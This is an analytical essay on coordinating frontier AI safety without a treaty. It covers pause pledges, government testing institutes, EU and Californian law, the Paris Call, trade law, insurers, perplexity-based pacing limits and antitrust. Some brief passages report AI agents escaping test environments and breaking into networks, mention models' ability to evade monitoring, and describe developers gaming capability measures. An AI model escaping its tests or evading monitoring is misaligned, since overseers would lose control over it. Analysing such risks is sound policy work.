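According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. OpenAI, for instance, wrote in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The institute says Anthropic's change came in the third version of its policy, released in February 2026.

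Pausing requires a developer to hold back while its rivals may continue, and the Seoul commitments impose no penalty on rivals that do. There is a reasonable argument for the new conditions, which let a promise to pause lapse when a competitor behaves recklessly, because a lone pause might protect nobody if a less careful company would release an equally dangerous model a month later. But a promise with such conditions gives the public little protection during a race, when they would need it most.

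In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on several well-funded developers, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under verifiable terms. The institute points out that nobody specified what would trigger such a pause or who would decide when to end it.

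Some revisions have expanded the frameworks. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation and the company's internal use of its own models, and Meta's describes threats in more detail. Companies can strengthen or weaken a framework within weeks, much faster than a committee can revise a standard. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026, whereas ICH took 20 years to make its first correction to E6.

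### The government institutes

The UK and the United States set up AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments followed. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes formed in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States.

Several of these bodies have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. In December 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on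 the science of testing, with the UK as coordinator. NIST (2026), which houses CAISI, said the centre would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement.

The change of name may matter less than it seems, because the network's joint tests had been about methods from the start. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a joint test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The next test covered AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls it the network's largest so far. The United States does not appear among the participants in either test.

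Singapore led one half of the exercise on agents, which used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to test whether two models would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. In English, the agents behaved safely only about 40% of the time. The best combinations of model and risk reached 60 to 70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise in which models only answered questions, though the testers warned that the two exercises covered different models and topics. The testers also had two other AI models grade the agents' behaviour. One disagreed with human judgements in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, and in most languages they were too lenient.

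The other half, led by the UK, tested hacking skills and showed that test results can easily mislead. The two agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have understated their abilities. Raising a setting that makes output more random made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other.

These details can affect whether a model crosses a Seoul threshold. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards for any model that solves half of a set of hacking tasks. If a faulty test environment cuts a model's score from 55% to 45%, the company can release the model without the safeguards and still claim to have kept its promise. Shared test methods would make this harder, and agreeing on them is mostly a coordination problem, like choosing a single heart-rhythm study at ICH. The network finished its first guidance for outside evaluators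 in the summer of 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities.

Unlike drug regulators, the institutes generally cannot keep a product off the market. The network also kept the tested models anonymous, so the poor results put no pressure on the models' developers.

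### How the pledges entered law

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, describes one way to fulfil them. Signing the code is optional, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. The Future of Life Institute expects European standards to replace the code in August 2027 or later.

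The code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign must write a safety framework, as under the Seoul commitments, but must also send it, with a report on each model, to a supervisor, the Commission's AI Office. They must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity, and send updates every four weeks until they resolve the problem. The Act gave the Commission the power to fine these companies from August 2026, up to a maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

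Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined. Meta still has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way. Mistral has not published a framework, but this does not necessarily breach the code, which asks companies to publish a summary only if that would help reduce risks.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish and follow a safety framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. This makes a company's own promises legally binding, which neither the Seoul commitments nor the G7 code could do. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's version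 allows 72 hours for ordinary reports.

But SB 53 sets no thresholds of its own, and a company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of revenue for any company above the law's revenue limit. Anthropic has written a separate framework to comply with the Californian and European laws, so California may not be able to enforce everything in Anthropic's better-known scaling policy.

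The laws seem to have had some influence. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. A similar rush preceded the Paris summit, though the companies might have updated their frameworks anyway as their models improved. Compliance also looks uneven in the companies' written policies. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of incidents, although California's law already required it to report critical ones.

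Neither law requires developers to promise publicly not to build or release a model that crosses a stated threshold, which is the most demanding part of the Seoul text. The European code comes closer, because signatories must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before proceeding and must explain their reasoning to the AI Office.

### From the Paris Call to Bridgetown

Governments' diplomatic activity on AI increased sharply in the autumn of 2026, after AI systems had escaped their tests and broken into real computer networks. In September, 22 leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland's office published. They called for mandatory testing before release and asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene governments when a model crossed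 a capability threshold. No American or Chinese leader was an original signatory.

AI developers signed the Paris Call on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The companies promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to maintain a way to shut down models under their control, including during training. They also promised to support independent evaluation, but only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could keep that promise without changing its practices.

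Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the Paris Call contains no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thought it was too weak. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US treasury secretary joined the discussion.

The UN has been building its own forums more slowly. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Neither can bind a company or a government, but they include countries that the summits left out. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that, according to UN Secretary-General António Guterres, 111 of the countries at the July dialogue had never taken part in a discussion of AI before. On 22 November the panel released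 a brief on helping countries to test AI in their own languages, since models can be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. At the General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI in 2026, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

The day after the panel's brief came out, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres called on states to start discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) report that he wanted the framework within a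 year. That is ambitious, since WHO took about two years to get from its 1979 meeting to the formula code. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to keep governments to the timetable. The summit's Call to Action mostly asks for investment in AI capacity in poorer countries.

Two leaders at the summit suggested ways to put pressure on developers. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that the terms of sale should let a country buying access to a model cut it off in an emergency. President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to enter markets. Barbados is too small a market to insist on such terms alone, and France would need the rest of the EU to agree, because the AI Act sets the rules for selling models throughout the single market.

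## Ways to coordinate on advanced AI without a treaty

Mottley and Macron both wanted a developer's access to customers to depend on its behaviour. The Seoul commitments included no such condition. Researchers had looked for this kind of pressure for years. In *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), Peter Cihon argued that ISO, IEC and similar bodies could spread safe practices between countries, partly because WTO rules push governments towards international standards. But he thought these bodies worked mostly on market efficiency and ethical concerns. In a passage that Fort quotes, he wrote that this might not be enough to create "a culture of responsible deployment". In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues sketched a new organisation that would set standards for advanced AI, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance.

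Neither idea works unless countries and companies have a reason to comply. That reason might come from regulators, trade law, pressure on whole countries, private companies that developers depend on, or an agreement among developers.

### A council of regulators and developers

ICH's guidelines change what companies do because the regulators who help write them can refuse to approve a drug. A similar council for AI would bring together the EU's AI Office, similar regulators elsewhere and the leading developers. They might agree on how to test whether a new model can help someone make biological weapons, and how hard testers must try to draw out its abilities. Each regulator would then require the results before a release. Developers would have a reason to take part because they would help design the tests, and would save money by running one shared set instead of a different set for each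 regulator.

The council would need members that can keep a model off the market. The European Commission partly qualifies. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and to require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it. But the AI Act doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model. A developer that uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may then release the model unless the Commission intervenes. A developer can also choose not to release a model in the EU, as Meta did in 2024 with a model that handles images, citing uncertainty about the rules.

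The United States has gone further, on a weaker legal basis. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

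The American government can evidently stop an AI release, but it has no published guideline. AI developers therefore have to guess which results will satisfy it, unlike drug companies, which know before they start a heart-rhythm study what result the FDA will accept. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the secrecy continued into November. Foreign regulators can't adopt criteria they haven't seen, and a later administration could drop the arrangement. China's internet regulator has required companies to register public generative AI services before launch since 2023, but its reviews focus on political content.

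A regulator that controls sales also has little power over a model that its developer uses only internally. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. A developer can thus benefit from a model before any customer buys it, while a drug company earns nothing from an unapproved drug. Supporters of a council could answer that drug regulators influence conduct years before a sale. Companies follow E6 during a trial because they will need the results later, and an AI regulator could likewise reject a model whose developer had kept no records of how it tested and guarded the model during training. That would influence developers who want to sell, but the inspection might come after the dangerous period.

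### Trade law

The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade has a clause much like the one that gave Codex standards their weight. Governments must base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. The WTO presumes that a rule that follows such a standard is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Peru used the clause in 2002 against an EU rule that reserved the name "sardines" for one European species. The Appellate Body held that the EU should have used a Codex standard that allowed names such as "Pacific sardines", and the EU changed its rule.

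An AI standard could gain similar weight, depending on who writes it. The food safety agreement names Codex as a standard-setter, but the agreement on technical barriers doesn't specify one. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the Appellate Body held that a standard counts as international only if the body that wrote it is open to every WTO member. SC 42 would probably pass this test. Fort would have the Seoul signatories set safety thresholds because they can move quickly, but to pass the test they would have to open their group to every WTO member, which would slow them somewhat.

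The agreement also covers only goods. Most customers use frontier models over the internet, which probably counts as a service, and the WTO's rules on standards for services are much weaker. The agreement would more clearly cover a robot or medical device with a model inside it.

National security creates a larger gap. The agreement lists it among the legitimate aims of a regulation, so a government could argue that an international AI standard does not suit its security needs. The WTO's main trade agreement has a broader exception for essential security interests. In 2019 a panel ruled that a country cannot simply declare that the exception applies, and in 2022 other panels rejected the American claim that it covered tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States kept the tariffs and appealed to the Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019 because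 the United States blocks appointments. Governments regard frontier AI as a security matter, and they have better reason to do so than with steel, so a complainant would have a weak case and might never get a final ruling.

Even a working WTO would restrain strict governments rather than push lax ones to regulate, as the Codex cases showed. A small country that wants to regulate might still value the protection WTO rules offer. If it copied an SC 42 standard and a large exporter complained, the exporter would have to overcome the presumption in the small country's favour.

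### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes inspecting governments instead of companies. An international organisation would set minimum standards for how countries oversee their AI developers, audit each country, and certify those that met the standards. To give governments a reason to comply, member states would refuse imports that contain AI from uncertified countries or rely on it somewhere in their supply chain. They might also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

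Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise their airlines, but it can't ground a plane. The United States does its own assessments against the agency's standards, and if a country fails, its airlines can't add American routes. After the United States downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines could not add American routes for more than two years while their government fixed its oversight.

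Trager and colleagues' other model is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its recommendations are not binding, but it publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses, and banks treat those countries with suspicion. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated for the International Monetary Fund in 2021 that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average, so governments hurry to pass the required laws. In its own 2022 review, the task force found that about three-quarters of countries had put its recommendations into law satisfactorily. But nearly all those it had assessed were still poor or middling at getting banks and other businesses to prevent money laundering. A body that certified countries' AI oversight would face the same problem with governments that other standard-setters face with companies, which is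 that they adopt standards on paper without putting them fully into practice.

Countries that restricted trade in uncertified AI would also have to identify goods made with its help. An aviation authority knows which country supervises an airline, but a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer designed a car door with help from an uncertified model. Restricting chips is more practical because a few companies in a few countries make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them.

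The scheme is hardest to apply to the countries that matter most. The United States can shut out Mexican airlines, but hardly any country could do without American AI, and trying to exclude China would provoke retaliation. A group of certified countries could start without some of the major powers and grow as exclusion became more damaging, as the group against money laundering did. But the United States helped found that group, and its refusal to sign the Paris Call makes a similar start unlikely for now.

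### Cloud providers, insurers and large buyers

Private companies could make some of the same demands without waiting for a government. Browser makers forced certificate authorities to follow rules by threatening to stop accepting their certificates. AI developers need computing power and customers, and usually want insurance, so any of these suppliers or customers could insist on a safety standard.

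Cloud providers would easily notice a large training run. A run of 10²⁶ operations, on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would take 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 32,000 chips running for 90 days. A provider could refuse to rent that much capacity unless the customer showed an outside audit of its safety framework. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a milder rule, under which American cloud companies would identify foreign customers and report large training runs.

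A cloud provider can see how much computing a customer uses without knowing what the customer's model can do. Providers may also have conflicts of interest, since Google and Microsoft build their own models, and Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic. Meta and xAI run their own data centres and could ignore a rule applied by cloud providers. Google's action against Symantec showed that a gatekeeper with a conflict of interest can still be useful, but anyone could check that accusation in public logs, whereas outsiders cannot read the logs of a training run.

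Insurers have a good record of preventing steam boiler explosions. From the 1860s, American insurers sent inspectors to their customers' factories, because every explosion they prevented saved them a claim. An AI insurer could charge less to developers with good security and testing, but this would matter only if courts held developers liable for harm. In his second essay on pacing the frontier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI law should not shield them from liability. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him on this, and also that liability alone isn't enough.

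Insurers price risks using past claims, and there are none for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. They also can't pay for losses larger than their capital. The nuclear industry faced this problem in the 1950s, and Congress capped its liability so that companies would build reactors. In 2025 several large insurers asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies, which suggests that they would rather avoid the risk than manage it. Insurance may still improve routine security, such as protection against the theft of customer data, where claims are frequent enough for insurers to learn from.

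Large buyers have the most direct leverage. A bank or a defence ministry could make a published test result a condition of its contract without needing a law. However, it would mostly ask about harm to itself, such as leaked data or wrong answers. A bank has little reason to pay extra to prevent a stranger from using the same model to make a pathogen, because it would lose no more than anyone else. A government has more reason to pay when it buys on the public's behalf.

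### Limits that developers agree among themselves

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of how well its models since GPT-3.5 predict text. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based on this and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want limits on how far AI may exceed people, and that these could loosen as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

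The suggested yardstick is perplexity. Before a language model learns to follow instructions, it trains on huge amounts of text by predicting the next word or word fragment, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how uncertain it remains:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gave three successive words probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Researchers call the average inside the brackets the loss. A better model has a lower loss and a lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid developers to go below a certain value.

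Altman and Brockman did not propose a value for the first limit, suggest a penalty or name anyone to check compliance. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the post "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a fair description of the text, but a shared measurement would at least give developers something definite to argue about, which the Seoul commitments did not.

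Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for solving problems. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model.

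Kaplan also thinks companies could deliberately worsen a model's loss without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that a developer could build to never write the letter Z. Because the model gives every word with a Z a probability of zero, and −ln 0 is infinite, its perplexity is infinite. An auditor would catch this trick but might miss a subtler one, such as a change in how the model splits words into fragments.

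His last objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies to spend more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce a model with aims its developers did not intend. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. He would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

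These measures cover more of what people worry about, but developers can game them too. A developer can make a finished model look weaker or test it carelessly, and the government institutes' joint exercises showed how easily a faulty test environment lowers a score. Loss has the advantage that an outsider could measure it on one shared set of texts.

Larsen and colleagues add that during almost any slowdown, research would continue and developers would accumulate better training methods that they were not using. A company could then catch up very quickly if the limit ended or if it broke the limit. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining methods too. They also think that existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training. Even so, they support the proposal as it stands, provided a reasonable third party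 judges compliance, because a delay would give people more time and the developers could add to a weak standard later.

Developers have held back a little on their own. OpenAI says that in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and pausing for weeks is much easier than accepting the open-ended limits that Altman and Brockman have in mind.

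### Competition law

An agreement among rivals to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like a cartel. On 18 September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, seeking triple damages and an injunction. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers, who may have got worse products for their money.

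*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and have no leaked emails. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, but they treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the antitrust risk.

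The Trump administration seems unlikely to support an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption, though he was giving a personal opinion (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and favor structured safety talks instead.

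Lawyers mostly think an antitrust exemption for joint safety work is unnecessary. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that companies already have more room for such work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of unnamed experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most wanted guidance from the authorities but no exemption. A company can, for example, ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. One panellist warned that courts may not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from badly designed buildings and bridges.

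Another panellist suggested a standard-setting organisation, which would be a body like SC 42. A 2004 law protects standards bodies from triple damages if they notify the government of their work, but it does not protect the companies that take part. Much of the companies' legal risk depends on what they agree to. Agreeing on how to measure loss is ordinary standards work, but agreeing not to go below a certain loss restricts what they sell. In Pachocki's version, each developer adopts the limit individually. That may help in court, though promises that depend on each other still resemble an agreement.

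If Congress imposed the limit, companies that obeyed it would not be colluding. In his second essay, Amodei calls for such a law, with risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators in each company, and a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without human involvement.

### The case for a binding agreement

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposals for international agreements and concluded that voluntary commitments and broad principles are too weak. They reason that competition between states could lead each to neglect safety, that the harm would cross borders, and that checking compliance requires cooperation because the supply chain for AI chips is global. They propose a "conditional" treaty that would allow developers to train a model above a set amount of computing only under strict oversight, with audits of the model and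 of the company's security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause the work if it found the risk unacceptable.

Treaty proposals usually start from computing power because inspectors can detect and count it. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each word fragment in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 1.7 trillion fragments uses about 10²⁴ operations, the threshold that Trager and colleagues suggested. Other thresholds in the review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold difference. Any fixed threshold also goes out of date. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, a developer could match today's 10²⁴ model with an eighth of the computing after three years. One proposal has governments meet every year to revise the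 threshold, while some researchers would revise it every few months.

The treaty's pause also depends on tests that are still unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues cite the British institute's statement that its evaluations could not certify a model as safe. They also describe a dispute over the burden of proof. One researcher wants tests that would clearly persuade governments of a danger, such as a randomised trial of whether novices can make a biological weapon with a model's help. Others would require developers to prove that their models are safe, as companies must do with their products in other high-risk industries.

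Scholefield and colleagues are right that voluntary standards do little to stop states from racing each other. But the treaty also needs inspectors, reliable tests and penalties, which making a text binding does not by itself supply. It needs American and Chinese signatures too, which the far weaker Paris Call did not get. Work on common tests and audits would help the treaty's supporters even if governments began that work without a treaty.

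### How AI differs from drugs, food and telephones

Only a few companies develop frontier AI, while thousands make food. Having so few developers makes any limits they agree on easier to monitor and gives cloud providers fewer customers to watch. But it also makes a joint slowdown look more like a cartel, because those few companies control the market. It would weaken a council on the ICH model, since regulators would rely on the companies they were judging for expertise. Insurers would also have too few customers to learn from.

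Governments in the countries where AI is developed are competing to have the most powerful systems, whereas drug regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan had no such rivalry over medicines. OpenAI says in its post on limits that countries have a growing stake in the most capable systems. This competition most undermines trade law and country certification, which require large states to accept outside judgement on a matter of security. It also weakens any limit that only American companies observe. Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. That argument supports acting alone only while the lead lasts.

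Secrecy most affects the limits that developers agree among themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that even a cooperative developer withholds important evidence. METR saw inside information and could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish how much of its research AI does, how well it oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. The company also plans to give outside evaluators the same access as its own risk teams. If other developers did the same, rivals might trust each other's promises without seeing the details.

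Restraint is harder to sustain when cheating takes longer to notice. With the payoffs in the restraint table, *d*, the value today of a payoff of 1 next year, had to be at least ½ if the other firm retaliated after one year. If retaliation takes two years, the cheating firm profits twice, so the condition becomes *d*² ≥ ½, and *d* must be at least 0.71.

Fast change undermines trade law, which needs broadly based standards that take time to develop. It also undermines any rule tied to one way of building models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on frontier AI mostly assumed that progress came from larger pretraining runs, just when that method seemed to be reaching its limits and companies were turning to others. He was right about the shift to other methods. But Larsen and colleagues read OpenAI's loss curve as showing that pretraining sped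 up over the past year, so a regulator who had stopped watching pretraining would also have been mistaken.

Unlike a drug or a bad batch of maize, an AI model cannot be recalled once other people have downloaded it, and an AI system that escaped human control might be impossible to stop. Coordination that depends on insurers, courts or the WTO is therefore weaker against irreversible harm, because they all act after the damage. So does the European Commission if it withdraws a model already on sale. A council whose regulators decide before a model's release would protect better against such harm.

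It weakens the developers' agreement in another way. Suppose there is a probability *q* that a developer that cheats gets so far ahead that retaliation no longer hurts it. Holding back then pays only if

2 ≤ (1 − *q*) × 2(*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …), which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/(2 − *q*).

If *q* is ½, *d* has to be at least ⅔ instead of ½, and as *q* approaches 1, even a very patient developer does better by cheating.
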